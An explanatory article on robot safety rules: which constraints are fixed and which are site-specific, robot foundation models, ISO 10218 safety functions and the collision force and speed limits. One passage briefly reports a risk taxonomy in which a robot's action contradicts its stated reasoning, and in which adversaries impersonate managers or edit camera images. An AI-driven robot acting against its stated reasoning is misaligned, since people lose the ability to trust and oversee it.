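# Fixed safety constraints and site-specific rules for robots

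## Why is it hard to write one set of safety rules for every robot?

Engineers, standards bodies and lawmakers write rules to keep robots from injuring people or damaging what is around them. Some of these rules are fixed constraints, which hold wherever the robot works and which the people at the site cannot switch off. Others are site rules, which apply to one place, one task or one group of people. For most of the history of robotics, it hardly mattered which rules were fixed and which were site-specific, because robots rarely left the kind of place their makers had in mind. Now the same robot, or the same AI model inside different robots, can work in a factory, a home, a hospital or an armed force.

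Take one robot, with two arms and a set of wheels, and one request: "bring me the knife."

The safe way to hand someone a knife depends on where the robot works. In a factory, the person asking is probably an adult employee with some training and cut-resistant gloves, and the knife is a box cutter or a trimming blade. The main risk is to people walking past who are focused on their own work. In a family kitchen, the person asking may be a six-year-old, or a parent with a six-year-old standing between the robot and the drawer. On a surgical ward, the knife is a scalpel that must arrive sterile, so a quick wipe with a cloth, which would be fine at home, would contaminate it. In an army field kitchen, the cook wants to chop onions, and the job looks much like the one in the family kitchen without the children. But nearly everyone nearby carries a weapon, so a robot that refuses to pass blades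 to armed people, a sensible precaution in a living room, would be no use to the cook.

Some of a safe response is the same in all four places. The robot should keep the edge pointed away from people, avoid swinging the blade through a space where someone is standing, and hold on until the other person has the handle. The places differ in which object the word refers to, whether the robot should hand it over or put it down, how clean it must be, and how fast to carry it. They also differ in who may ask for it, and the robot should not bring it if the six-year-old is asking.

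Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *From bits to atoms*, a survey of safety research on AI-driven robots, that an instruction with no harmful language can still lead to a hazardous action, so a filter on the text will miss it. *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (2026) describes a similar gap in early benchmarks, which mostly checked whether a robot would abandon an openly dangerous instruction. In household tasks, the instruction is often neutral and the danger develops as the room changes.

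### Rules for one use

The traditional way to make a robot safe is to do a risk assessment for a given use and choose protective measures based on it. The assessment involves listing the hazards and judging how severe and how likely each harm is. A hazard is anything that could cause harm, such as the edge of a blade, the moving weight of an arm, or a drawer that shuts on a finger.

Suppose a robot arm trims the excess rubber off car door seals. The integrator, the firm that builds the robot into a working installation, knows which blade the arm holds, what path it follows and which workers come within its reach. Because the arm does only this one job, the list of hazards is short enough to work through. The blade could cut the operator who loads the seals, which is severe, and fairly likely if the operator reaches in early. An offcut could fly out, which is less severe. The integrator puts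 a guard around the blade and a sensor at the loading hatch, then checks what risk remains.

A robot's category depends on its intended use, which is the use the maker or integrator designs and documents it for. The draft robotics vocabulary from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) classes a robot as industrial, service or medical "according to its intended use" and treats its mechanical structure separately. *Definition Service Robots 2026* (2026), from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), quotes the 2021 edition, which defines a medical robot as one "intended to be used as medical electrical equipment". The same arm could therefore change category without any physical modification. That can change which rules apply, because ISO 10218-2, the standard for industrial robot installations, excludes military, medical, consumer and service robots from its scope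 (ISO, 2025).

### One model, many bodies

A robot foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that can direct many kinds of robot in many tasks. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2, released on 30 July 2026, is a good example of how such models broaden a robot's intended use. Parada (2026) observes in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* that most robots run narrow, repetitive sequences that people have programmed or steer remotely. Gemini Robotics 2 is a family of three models designed for much more open-ended work.

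One of the three, Gemini Robotics ER 2, is a vision-language model (VLM) that takes in text, images, video and sound, and answers in text. The other two are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which turn images and instructions into robot movements. The smaller VLA runs on the robot itself, without an internet connection. It takes in an instruction, camera images and readings of the robot's joints, and outputs numbers that drive the motors.

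If someone asked the robot for a knife, a vision-language model (VLM) would use the request and the view of the room to plan the steps (go to the drawer, find the knife, take it to the person). It would pass them one at a time to a vision-language-action model (VLA), which produces the motion. If any part of the system recognizes that the person asking is six years old, it is most likely the VLM, because the VLA outputs joint movements, which look much the same whoever receives the knife.

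Robots' bodies vary a good deal. Parada describes the larger VLA controlling Apollo 2, a walking humanoid from Apptronik, and a Franka Duo, a two-armed platform with simple two-fingered grippers. In Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, the VLM directs Spot, a Boston Dynamics robot, to fetch a popcorn snack. The on-device VLA can adapt to a new two-armed body in a few hours, usually from fewer than 200 examples, even one with a very different shape and different sensors.

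A model can adapt to a new robot body without controlling it reliably. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), the model's published fact sheet, reports tests on two robots that were not in the model's main training. As the hours of data per task increased, the success rate rose from 6.7% to 53.3% on one of them, the SO101, and from 24.4% to 75.6% on the other, made by Dexmate. The previous version reached only 6.7% and 33.3%. These figures measure whether the robot finished the task, not whether it was safe. Still, a careful integrator would probably want more than a few hours to assess the risks of an unfamiliar machine, and the range of machines keeps growing. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, announced a successor on 10 November 2026, and Google DeepMind's product page, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, says it can control any type of robot, from tabletop machines to full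 humanoids.

Google DeepMind says the intended use of its on-device VLA is "to serve as a core component in robotics systems" that respond to spoken or written instructions and act in a given environment. The car-seal trimmer had one blade and one operator, but this description doesn't specify the tool, the task or the people, so nobody could do a risk assessment from it.

Google DeepMind partly makes up for this by ruling out some uses. The fact sheet for the on-device VLA places the risks of mobile platforms and whole-body control outside its scope, because the developers evaluated the model mainly on stationary two-armed robots. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) forbids using the VLM in safety-critical areas, such as healthcare and transportation, and in any other area where safety protocols are vital and a malfunction could foreseeably lead to death, injury or property damage.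 Carrying a knife to someone seems to fall under this ban. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* tells prospective testers that the company has not tried its models on every make of robot, and that testers are responsible for safe and appropriate use.

This position is defensible for a component supplier, just as a steel mill does not assess the risks of every knife made from its steel. But it assumes that someone further down the supply chain will do the assessment. A family that buys a robot generally has no one to do this, whereas a factory has an integrator.

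### Physical and semantic safety

Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* that safety for a robot of this kind depends on context, and that the older methods of robotics cover only physical safety. The physical state of the robot and its surroundings at time t, written x(t), is where everything is and how fast it is moving. F is the set of states that count as unsafe, such as any in which the blade is within ten centimetres of a face. The robot is physically safe if x(t) never enters F. Once an engineer has written F down, decades of control theory provide methods for keeping the robot out of it, often with strong guarantees.

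Semantic safety covers common-sense constraints that depend on what things are and mean. Sinha and colleagues give the examples of keeping peanuts away from anyone with an allergy, cutting up a blueberry before a one-year-old gets it and never draping a blanket over a space heater. A controller can't infer an allergy from a peanut's position, so to write down F for cases like these, an engineer would need a state that includes who is allergic to what, what each object is for and what people are likely to do with it next. Sinha and colleagues consider such a state extremely hard to define.

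They also treat physical and semantic safety as the ends of a spectrum, with a blurred border between them. A case is closer to the semantic end the more the judgement depends on context and the longer the harm takes to occur. Swinging a blade towards a hand is near the physical end, because the injury would follow within a fraction of a second. Leaving the knife at the edge of the counter, where a toddler could find it after lunch, is near the semantic end.

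Even a rule written for one building can be too general, because whether an action is safe can depend on when the robot does it. For example, switching off a building's electricity is safe only during scheduled maintenance.

Contextual hazards, both physical and semantic, are the first of three groups in their taxonomy of risks. The second is misalignment, where the robot acts against people's values even though the user meant well. The robot may plan the wrong action, or it may carry out a good plan badly, as when it picks up a bag of chips as planned but crushes the chips. Its action may also contradict its stated reasoning. The third group is adversarial actors, people who misuse the robot or attack it, for instance by editing a warning sign out of its camera images. Site rules are most useful against contextual hazards, since the people on site know about the allergy and the maintenance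 schedule. They can be a weakness against adversaries, because if a ward manager can relax a rule for a good reason, someone could impersonate the manager to get it relaxed.

Sinha and colleagues call listing all the semantic constraints "infeasible". Theirs is a position paper about notional robots, so they assert this more than they demonstrate it, but rough arithmetic supports them. A home with 1,000 kinds of object contains 499,500 possible pairs. A few of those pairs are dangerous, like bleach with ammonia or the blanket with the heater. Somebody would have to find them, and then also consider who is in the room and what time it is.

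Rules do not have to be written pair by pair. "Do not serve people food they are allergic to" covers every allergen, which greatly weakens the argument against general rules. But the robot still has to recognise that satay sauce contains peanuts and that a particular guest has the allergy, so the difficulty moves from writing the rule to applying it.

### Purpose, function and setting

General and specific rules are easier to compare after taking a rule apart into three levels. Its purpose is the harm it prevents. Its function is what the robot does to prevent that harm. Its setting is the number the function uses. Here is a rule about moving arms in three places, with invented numbers:

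| | Open factory floor | Family kitchen | Fenced robot cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Purpose** | The arm injures nobody | The arm injures nobody | The arm injures nobody |
| **Function** | Slow down when a person is near | Slow down when a person is near | Stop when someone opens the gate |
| **Setting** | At most 0.5 metres per second | At most 0.2 metres per second | Standstill within 0.5 seconds |

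Only the setting changes between the factory floor and the kitchen. Inside the fence, the function changes too, because the gate keeps people out of reach and the arm can run at full speed. The question of whether robots should have "the same speed limit everywhere" could refer to any of the three rows, and the answer for the bottom row is plainly no.

Setting the same speed limit for every robot can make protection less equal, particularly when one model runs many different bodies. The energy of a moving object is half its mass times the square of its speed. At 0.5 metres per second, an arm with 2 kilograms of moving weight carries 0.25 joules, while a 60-kilogram humanoid walking into someone carries 7.5 joules, thirty times as much. The humanoid would have to slow to about 9 centimetres per second to match the arm's energy. Energy is only a crude guide to injury, which also depends on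 the robot's shape and where it hits the person, and neither figure would be much use if the robot were holding a knife. Still, a speed limit that is safe for a tabletop arm is not automatically safe for a humanoid running the same software.

The purposes behind safety rules apply across sites better than the rules themselves do, though not perfectly. A surgical ward has a purpose that a factory lacks, keeping the blade sterile, and it can conflict with the others. A robot might have to choose between dropping a sterile scalpel and holding on to it near someone's hand.

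A broader problem with purposes is that they give a robot little to act on. "Injure nobody" is correct for all three columns of the table, but it isn't a command a motor can execute. The best-known attempt at universal rules, the Three Laws of Robotics from Isaac Asimov's 1942 story "Runaround", has the same problem in every law: a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm; it must obey human orders unless that breaks the First Law; and it must protect itself unless that breaks either of the others. Researchers have since tested the laws as instructions for real models, but the laws don't specify any functions or settings, so someone else has to. Read literally, the First Law would stop a robot from handing a surgeon a scalpel, because the surgeon will use it to cut someone open, and any looser reading needs a person to decide which cuts count as injuries.

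## What do factory robot standards fix, and what do they leave to the workplace?

ISO 10218, the main international safety standard for industrial robots, supplies the functions and settings that Asimov's laws lack, at least for factories and similar workplaces. The current edition came out in February 2025 after nearly eight years of work, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025). The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) notes that Part 1 grew from 50 pages to 95 and Part 2 from 72 to 223.

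### The arm and the cell

ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* (2025) covers the robot as its maker sells it, which includes only the arm, its controller and the means of programming it. The standard calls this "partly completed machinery". Without a tool or a job, the arm can already hit someone, but it can't yet cut or burn them.

Part 2 covers what the integrator builds. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025) defines a robot application as the robot together with its tool, the workpieces, the program for the task and any supporting machinery. A robot cell is an application with its safeguards in place. Nelson Shea, longtime head of the group that revised the standard, explains in *Warning! Explicit Content* (2025) that a cell does not need a fence. It can instead protect people with safety scanners, the robot's own safety functions, or light curtains, which stop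 the robot when someone breaks a beam.

Because of this split, the same arm can be acceptable in one cell and unacceptable in another. ISO's example compares a hot metal bolt, which is small but harmful, with a box of paper tissues, which is large but harmless. Suppose a plant moves an arm from packing tissues to passing hot bolts. The arm still meets Part 1 because it has not changed, but the integrator has to redo the risk assessment under Part 2 and may find that the cell now needs a fence.

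ISO also writes that it is "not possible to provide a list of all significant hazards" for robot applications, because there are so many of them. Sinha and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about common-sense constraints in homes. Agreement from a committee of factory specialists is significant because a factory is about the easiest place to make such a list. IDEC's *Behind the ISO 10218 series safety standards updates in 2025* (2026) reports that Part 2's annex of significant hazards grew from three pages to eight in the new edition. The integrator still has to look for hazards that the annex doesn't list.

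Robot foundation models are even harder to assess because the definition of an application includes the task program, so each new instruction arguably creates a new application. An integrator could avoid this by restricting the model to certain objects, tools and areas and assessing the worst it could do within those limits, but the customer would lose some of the flexibility they paid for.

Part 2 also applies to customers who do without an integrator, because its requirements cover the work of integration, whoever does it. Nelson Shea notes that many end users buy the equipment and put it together themselves, and may not realise that it applies to them.

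### Safety functions

A safety function is a control function, such as a protective stop, whose failure would raise the risk of injury. Nelson Shea says that the 2011 edition of Part 1 required just a few of them and the new one requires more than 20. An annex to Part 2 lists the safety functions of the whole application and marks each as mandatory, conditional (required if certain conditions hold) or optional. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, by a member of the ISO robotics committee, gives four of the entries:

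| Safety function | Status | Result | Default performance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | Mandatory | All hazardous machine functions cease | c |
| Protective stop | Mandatory | The hazardous functions that the protective devices control cease | d |
| Enabling function | Conditional | A protective stop | d |
| Reduced speed | Mandatory | The robot stays at or below the speed set for the application, which may be at most 250 mm/s | d |

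An emergency stop is the red button a person presses when something has gone wrong. A sensor or other safety device triggers a protective stop automatically, for instance when someone opens a gate or walks through a light curtain. The enabling function is for people who have to work close to a live robot, typically to program it. They hold a switch in its middle position, and the robot stops if they let go or clench their hand in fright.

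Reduced speed is also mainly for this kind of close work. At 250 mm/s, the arm takes two seconds to cover half a metre, which usually gives a technician time to step back. A robot running automatically behind a fence may go much faster.

The performance level is a grade from a (lowest) to e (highest) for how reliably the function must work. ISO 13849-1, a general standard for the safety-related parts of control systems, defines each grade by a range of probabilities of a dangerous failure per hour. A dangerous failure is one that leaves the function unable to do its job. At level d, the probability is between one in ten million and one in a million per hour, so a machine running nonstop would have one such failure every 114 to 1,140 years on average. At level c, the range is roughly 38 to 114 years.

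The emergency stop probably has a lower default than the protective stop because it is a backup. It works only if somebody notices the danger and reaches the button in time, so no sensible integrator relies on it as the main protection. But a worker who walks through a light curtain forty times a shift relies on the protective stop every time.

The new edition also requires a "normal stop" for routine use, such as at the end of a shift. This stop must bring the robot to rest safely, for example without dropping its load. IBF Solutions says one aim is to reduce misuse of the emergency stop, which people had been using as an off switch.

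### Taking the default or justifying another level

A cell's designer can take the default level from the annex or work out a different one through a fuller risk assessment, following the instructions in Part 2. IBF Solutions describes the annex as informative, meaning guidance, but ISO marks it as normative in its contents list, which means it contains requirements. The levels are still defaults, but a designer who departs from them has more to document.

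ISO 13849-1 offers a simple method for choosing a level. The designer judges whether the injury would be slight or serious, whether people are exposed to the hazard seldom or often, and whether they could avoid the harm once it began. On the robot that trims car door seals, a sensor at the loading hatch triggers a protective stop. The blade could take off a finger, the operator reaches in every minute or so, and the blade moves too fast to dodge, so the stop needs level e, one above the default. For a slow arm packing tissues, the injury would be a bruise and the worker could easily move away, so even with constant exposure the level is b.

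Most integrators will probably take the default because it saves work. That is reasonable in an ordinary cell, but the trimmer shows that the default can be too low.

The 2011 edition required level d and "category 3" for safety-related control functions generally. Under category 3, a function must be built so that a single fault cannot disable it. This usually means two parallel channels, such as two separate circuits that can each cut power to the motors. The new edition largely drops this blanket requirement. KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218* lists three ways to meet the new minimum. A designer can keep level d with category 3, use SIL 2 (roughly equivalent to level d on a parallel scale) with hardware that tolerates one fault, or use SIL 2 with a probability of dangerous failure below 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. The third option does not require a second channel.

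A committee member argues for the change in *The Revised Industrial Robot Safety Standard*, an ELE Times article from the chip maker Analog Devices. Modern semiconductors can be far more reliable than older mechanical parts and can check themselves for faults more often. In complex technology, systematic failures, such as design mistakes, are also a bigger worry than parts wearing out at random. For example, a second channel with the same faulty software will fail in the same way as the first.

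The committee chose the limit of 4.43 × 10⁻⁷, after years of debate, to match what two-channel designs traditionally achieve. A single channel with self-checks can meet it if the average time to a dangerous failure is 62 years and the checks catch 90% of dangerous faults. The old rules allowed a two-channel design whose checks caught only 60%, which would miss the new limit unless its average time to a dangerous failure was at least 43 years. Some designs that complied in 2011 were therefore less reliable than a single channel that complies now, so the revision did not simply relax the requirement.

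The argument about systematic failures is weaker than the argument from reliability, which uses a number that anyone can check. The failure rate covers random hardware faults, so it doesn't capture design mistakes any better than category 3 did. Analog Devices also sells the kind of chips that benefit from the change.

Even a low failure rate adds up over many machines. If 1,000 robots ran continuously and their protective stops had the highest failure rate the new limit allows, about four stops would fail dangerously each year. A failure would cause an injury only if someone were in the robot's way when it needed to stop.

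### Weak robots

The new Part 1 also puts robots that are too weak to do much harm in a separate class. The 2011 edition applied the same requirements to industrial robots of every size. A Class I robot now has a manipulator weighing 10 kg or less, a maximum force of 50 newtons (roughly the weight of a 5 kg bag) and a maximum speed of 250 mm/s. Its safety functions usually need only level b. All other robots are Class II, which IBF Solutions expects to include the vast majority of industrial robots.

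The class depends on what the arm is physically capable of, and Part 1 requires a test that measures its maximum force. Software that keeps a strong arm slow and gentle does not make it Class I. The class is an unusually firm fixed constraint because installing a different AI model, or editing the model's instructions, cannot move an arm from Class II to Class I.

The limits also keep the energy low. A 10 kg mass moving at 250 mm/s carries about 0.3 joules, slightly more than the 2 kg arm at 0.5 metres per second in the earlier example. But the class describes the arm without its tool. A Class I robot holding a scalpel can still cut someone badly, because a scalpel needs very little force to cut. The tool belongs to the application, so Part 2 covers that risk.

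### Collaborative applications

Manufacturers have long sold light, rounded arms as "collaborative robots", or "cobots", which suggests that people can safely work beside them. ISO has removed the term from both parts of the standard because, it says, "only the application" can be developed and validated as collaborative. The committee member from Analog Devices writes that there is "no such thing" as a cobot.

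This is right, because a cobot carrying a sheet of glass or an unguarded blade is dangerous to stand next to, however soft its casing. A big industrial arm can share a space with people if it has the right external equipment, such as a laser scanner that detects them as they approach. Calling the robot itself collaborative encourages buyers to think that the arm is safe as sold and that they can skip the risk assessment.

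Part 2 describes three methods for collaborative applications. In hand-guided control, a person leads the arm by hand. In speed and separation monitoring, the robot slows or stops to keep a sufficient distance from people. In power and force limiting, the robot may touch people, but not hard enough to injure them. The safety functions a cell needs can come from the robot, a separate protective device or both.

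These methods used to be in a separate document, ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification from 2016. Most of its requirements are now in Part 2. ISO still mentions the specification as a complementary document on its product page for Part 2, and Nelson Shea says it will eventually become a standard of its own.

### Where the standard stops

ISO 10218 applies to an "industrial environment", where access for the public is restricted and the people present are working adults. That includes warehouses and laboratories as well as factories. Part 2 excludes the following uses of industrial robots:

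- underwater, airborne and space use
- law enforcement and the military
- medical use, healthcare, and prosthetics or other aids for people with physical impairments
- service robots and consumer products to which the public can have access
- lifting or transporting people
- multi-purpose lifting machinery, such as cranes and forklift trucks

iTeh Standards' *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* has the same list except for the lifting machinery. Of the four places where someone asked for a knife, only the factory is within scope.

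ISO notes that laboratory automation does not count as medical or healthcare use, so the standard can cover an arm that sorts blood samples in a hospital laboratory. It would not cover the same arm if the hospital used it to hand things to patients.

Even in a factory, neither part of the standard covers uses with hygienic requirements, explosive environments or dangerous loads such as molten metal and acid. Both parts cover an arm mounted on a mobile platform but not the hazards of the platform driving around, so they address only some of the hazards of a two-armed robot on wheels. The United States has a separate series for industrial mobile robots, R15.08, whose final part came out in September 2026, according to Automation World's *New ANSI Standard Completes Industrial Mobile Robot Safety Series* (2026).

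Because of the exclusions, meeting ISO 10218 is not evidence that an industrial arm is safe in a kitchen, though they do not forbid putting one there. The judgements about warning signs, training and how people react are all based on adults at work, so they do not hold for a toddler.

### Legal status

Standards are voluntary, but the law can give manufacturers a strong reason to follow them. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026) added both parts of the 2025 edition to the EU's list of harmonised standards for machinery. It was published in the Official Journal on 7 September 2026 and took effect that day. A manufacturer who follows a listed standard gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning that authorities presume the machine meets the legal safety requirements the standard covers. A manufacturer who doesn't follow the standard has to show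 in some other way that the machine complies.

The decision that made this listing also repeals the whole list from 20 January 2027, when the EU Machinery Regulation replaces the Machinery Directive, so the listing gives manufacturers about four and a half months of presumed conformity. After that, they will need a listing under the Regulation for the same presumption. The decision also leaves the 2011 edition on the list, so for now a manufacturer can rely on either that edition's blanket requirement or the new edition's defaults.

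The United States has adopted both parts as ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025, which replaces the 2012 edition. The Association for Advancing Automation (A3), an industry body, published it in September 2025, according to The Robot Report's *Updated ANSI/A3 standards address industrial robot safety* (2025). A3 has since added a Part 3, on the use of robot cells. Robotics 24/7's *A3 releases Part 3 of ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025 Robot Safety Standard* explains that American experts developed it with Canadian colleagues because ISO standards do not set requirements for users. This is a considerable gap in the international version, because the deployer runs the cell for years after the integrator has finished.

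### Sorting the rules

The standard's contents fit the three levels of purpose, function and setting fairly well:

| | The same in every cell | Decided for each cell |
|---|---|---|
| **Purpose** | Protect working adults from the robot and its tools | Which injuries are likely, such as burns from hot bolts or cuts from a blade |
| **Function** | Emergency stop, protective stop, reduced speed, normal stop | Whether to use a fence, a scanner or a collaborative method |
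| **Setting** | Reduced speed of at most 250 mm/s; the limits for Class I | The actual reduced speed; the performance level, if the designer rejects the default |

In the EU, the purposes come largely from the law. ÚNMS SR's *STN EN ISO 10218-2:2025* (2025), the Slovak edition of Part 2, includes a table that matches the directive's essential requirements to clauses of the standard. For example, it matches the requirement on loss of stability to a clause on stability and another on the installation instructions. The directive sometimes requires a specific function, such as an emergency stop, rather than just stating a purpose.

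The standard rarely fixes a setting completely or leaves it completely open. Reduced speed has a ceiling, and the integrator can choose any lower value. Performance levels have a default, which the integrator can replace by giving reasons. A normative annex in Part 2 covers how to calculate the distance between a moving robot and a person, using the integrator's figures for the cell. The annex with the limits for physical contact is only informative.

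## How hard may a robot touch a person, and how close may it come?

Power and force limiting, one of the collaborative methods in ISO 10218-2, needs a limit on how hard the robot may touch a person. Speed and separation monitoring, another of the methods, needs a minimum distance between them. These settings are meant to prevent injury everywhere, but their values vary a great deal. By the calculation below, the same arm may hit a hand at 1.35 metres per second but a face at only 0.13 metres per second.

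### Clamping and bumping

In quasi-static contact, or clamping, the robot can trap part of the body against something else, such as a hand between the gripper and the table. In transient contact, or bumping, it hits a body part that is free to move away. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026) explains that ISO/TS 15066, the 2016 specification, treats a contact as transient if it lasts less than half a second. Because tissue tolerates a short load better than a long one, the specification allows twice as much force in transient contact as in clamping, except on the skull, forehead and face.

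The specification sets limits for 12 body regions. DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), a guide from the umbrella body of Germany's workplace accident insurers, lists all of them. A contact must stay within both a force limit, in newtons, and a pressure limit, in newtons per square centimetre. Pressure matters most for edges and corners, and force for broad or padded surfaces, which may feel comfortable on the skin but can still overload deeper tissue or knock the person over.

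Zanella and colleagues report that ISO kept these limits unchanged in the 2025 edition of Part 2, so the 2016 numbers are still current. But they may soon change. *Collaborative safety*, a project page from the German standards institute DIN, shows that work began in June 2025 on a new version of the specification, covering "biomechanical thresholds and data".

### From a force to a speed

A robot's controller can't act on a force limit before a collision, because there is no force until the robot touches someone. The controller therefore needs a speed limit, which the specification derives from a simple model of a collision.

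The model has two masses with a spring between them. The robot, with mass m_R, moves at speed v towards a body part of mass m_H, which is at rest. The spring represents the person's flesh, and its stiffness, k, is the force it takes to compress it by a given distance. On contact, the robot slows down, the body part speeds up and the spring compresses. The force peaks when both masses are moving at the same speed, u. The total momentum doesn't change, so:

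m_R v = (m_R + m_H) u

The kinetic energy falls from ½ m_R v² before the collision to ½ (m_R + m_H) u² at the peak. Substituting for u, the difference comes to ½ μ v², where:

1/μ = 1/m_H + 1/m_R

The quantity μ is called the reduced mass, and it is always smaller than either of the two masses. The missing energy has gone into squeezing the spring. A spring that pushes back with force F stores an energy of F²/2k. Setting ½ μ v² equal to F²/2k gives the speed at which the force just reaches its limit:

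v = F / √(μk)

Only some of a robot arm's mass acts at the point of contact, so the specification counts half the mass of the moving parts plus the whole load, as Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi (2023) explain in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066*. For an arm with 20 kg of moving parts and a 2 kg load, m_R is 12 kg. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) reports that the final draft of the 2025 text also halves the robot's mass.

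For a bump on the hand, F is 280 newtons, k is 75 newtons per millimetre (75,000 per metre) and m_H is 0.6 kg. The reduced mass is 0.57 kg, so the speed limit is 280 / √(0.57 × 75,000), or about 1.35 metres per second. For the chest, F is again 280 newtons, but k is 25 newtons per millimetre and m_H is 40 kg. The reduced mass is 9.23 kg and the speed limit is about 0.58 metres per second.

The hand is so light that the robot's arm knocks it aside before much energy goes into squeezing it. This matters more than the chest's softness, even though the chest is three times softer than the hand and has the same force limit.

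The table gives the specification's values for six regions, as Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi reproduce them, with the bumping forces doubled where the rule allows. The last column shows the result for the example arm.

| Body region | Clamping force (N) | Bumping force (N) | Stiffness (N/mm) | Effective mass (kg) | Speed limit for a bump (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 | 65 | 75 | 4.4 | 0.13 |
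| Skull and forehead | 130 | 130 | 150 | 4.4 | 0.19 |
| Lower legs | 130 | 260 | 60 | 75 | 0.33 |
| Chest | 140 | 280 | 25 | 40 | 0.58 |
| Abdomen | 110 | 220 | 10 | 40 | 0.72 |
| Hands and fingers | 140 | 280 | 75 | 0.6 | 1.35 |

The effective mass is how much of the body's mass resists the blow. A lower leg counts as 75 kg, the mass of a whole person, because someone standing on it can't easily pull it back. Although there are figures for the head, DGUV advises integrators to lay out the cell so that the robot can't touch anyone's head, and to measure the loads wherever they can't fully rule out contact.

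In this model, the force on the hand peaks about 4 milliseconds after contact, and the force on the chest after about 30. A robot that stops when it detects a collision can avoid pushing further, but it usually stops too late to prevent the first peak, so the limit has to apply to its speed before contact.

The robot's mass affects the speed limit less for some body parts than for others. If all 60 kg of a walking humanoid counted as m_R, its limit for the hand would be 1.33 metres per second, almost the same as a robot arm's. Its limit for the chest would be 0.36 metres per second, because the chest is too heavy to be pushed aside easily. So even a speed limit that depends on the body region can't simply be applied to a different robot.

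Few factories have sensors that can reliably detect which part of the body a robot is about to hit. Zanella and colleagues calculated how this affects the speed limit for a Franka Emika Panda, a light research arm, with no tool or load. If the only possible contact is a bump to a free hand, the average limit is 2.2 metres per second, and for the chest it is 1.5. If clamping someone's face can't be ruled out, the limit falls to 0.10. A site that can keep heads out of the arm's reach can therefore run it much faster without accepting more force on anyone.

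They also criticise the half-the-mass shortcut, because the mass that someone feels in a collision, called the effective mass, depends on the arm's pose and the direction of the blow. For the Panda, the shortcut generally gave lower speeds than necessary. But in some poses an arm's effective mass can be higher than the shortcut's estimate, which makes the calculated speed too high.

### When the hand cannot move away

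A more serious criticism, from Zanella and colleagues, is that the specification lowers the permitted force for a clamped body part but still calculates the speed as if that part could recoil. For the example arm and a clamped hand, the permitted force falls from 280 newtons to 140, which gives a speed of 0.68 metres per second.

A hand flat against a table can't recoil, so they argue that m_H should be infinite. The reduced mass is then the robot's full 12 kg, and the speed limit falls to 0.15 metres per second, less than a quarter of the specification's figure.

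The physics supports them, since the table won't move and the trapped body part has to absorb all the arm's energy. The error may matter less in practice, because DGUV tells integrators to measure the force and pressure of likely contacts, using a spring and sensors on a device that stays fixed in place. Like the table, this device can't recoil, so an integrator who measures a clamping contact should notice that 0.68 metres per second is too fast, though one who relies on the formula alone would not.

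DGUV also recommends repeating measurements after certain changes, including a change of program. This is manageable for an arm that runs the same program for a year. For a robot controlled by a foundation model, the integrator would instead have to measure the worst contact that its force and speed limits allow.

### Where the limits come from

The pressure limits come from a University of Mainz study that tested 100 healthy adults at 29 points on the body. The experimenters pressed a small, angular plunger slowly against each point to find where a feeling of pressure turned into pain. Each limit is the third quartile of the results, according to DGUV, which means that three quarters of the volunteers began to feel pain at or below the permitted pressure.

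Pain normally begins well before injury, so limits based on pain leave a margin of safety. *The influence of contact body size on superficial and deep tissue pain* (Lucas, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that it takes about three times as much force to cause an injury as to cause slight pain. Researchers can also ethically measure pain in volunteers. However, a robot that stays within these limits may still cause pain.

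The force limits are instead based on a review of 180 publications. DGUV describes them as thresholds for injuries below level 1 on the Abbreviated Injury Scale, where level 1 is a minor injury, so their purpose differs slightly from that of the other limits, which are about pain. The doubling for bumps also comes from earlier publications, most of which suggested a factor greater than two.

Later experiments suggest that the force limits are not very cautious, at least as limits on pain. Han, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds*, pressed a probe against 40 healthy men at 29 points. Pain began at about 24 to 107 newtons, depending on the point, and became unbearable at about 90 to 430. The clamping limit is above 107 newtons for every region except the face. But the probe was only 14 mm across, and with so small a contact the pressure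 limit might well be reached before the force limit.

Lucas and colleagues tested how the size of the contact affects the force at which pain begins. They pressed three square aluminium blocks, 7, 14 and 24 mm wide, against the arms and hands of 11 men aged 23 to 58. The middle block took the most force to cause pain at all six points, although the large block spreads the load more and so should have taken the most. Just above the elbow, pain began at an average of 20 newtons with the small block, 64 with the middle one and 32 with the large one, all below the 150-newton clamping limit for the upper arm.

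Going from the middle block to the large one nearly tripled the contact area but halved the force needed to cause pain. Lucas and colleagues don't know why, though they suspect that the load shifts from the skin to deeper tissue. The result conflicts with a common way of adjusting the limits, described by Zanella and colleagues, in which doubling the contact area doubles the permitted force and therefore the permitted speed. The study had 11 subjects and an experimenter turned a crank by hand, so it would be premature to change the limits because of this result. But it is a good reason to measure an unusual contact rather than scale up a number from the table.

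These studies tested a narrow range of people. Park, Han and colleagues (2019) tested 90 Korean men in *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots*. DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements* describes two follow-up projects with the Fraunhofer research institute IFF that measured impacts directly, partly to check the values taken from the literature. The results have gone to the standards committees for the next revision.

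### Sharp tools

Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification* reports that Nelson Shea asked at a 2016 robot safety conference whether a force-limited robot handling a knife was an acceptable collaborative application. It is almost certainly unacceptable if anyone can touch the blade.

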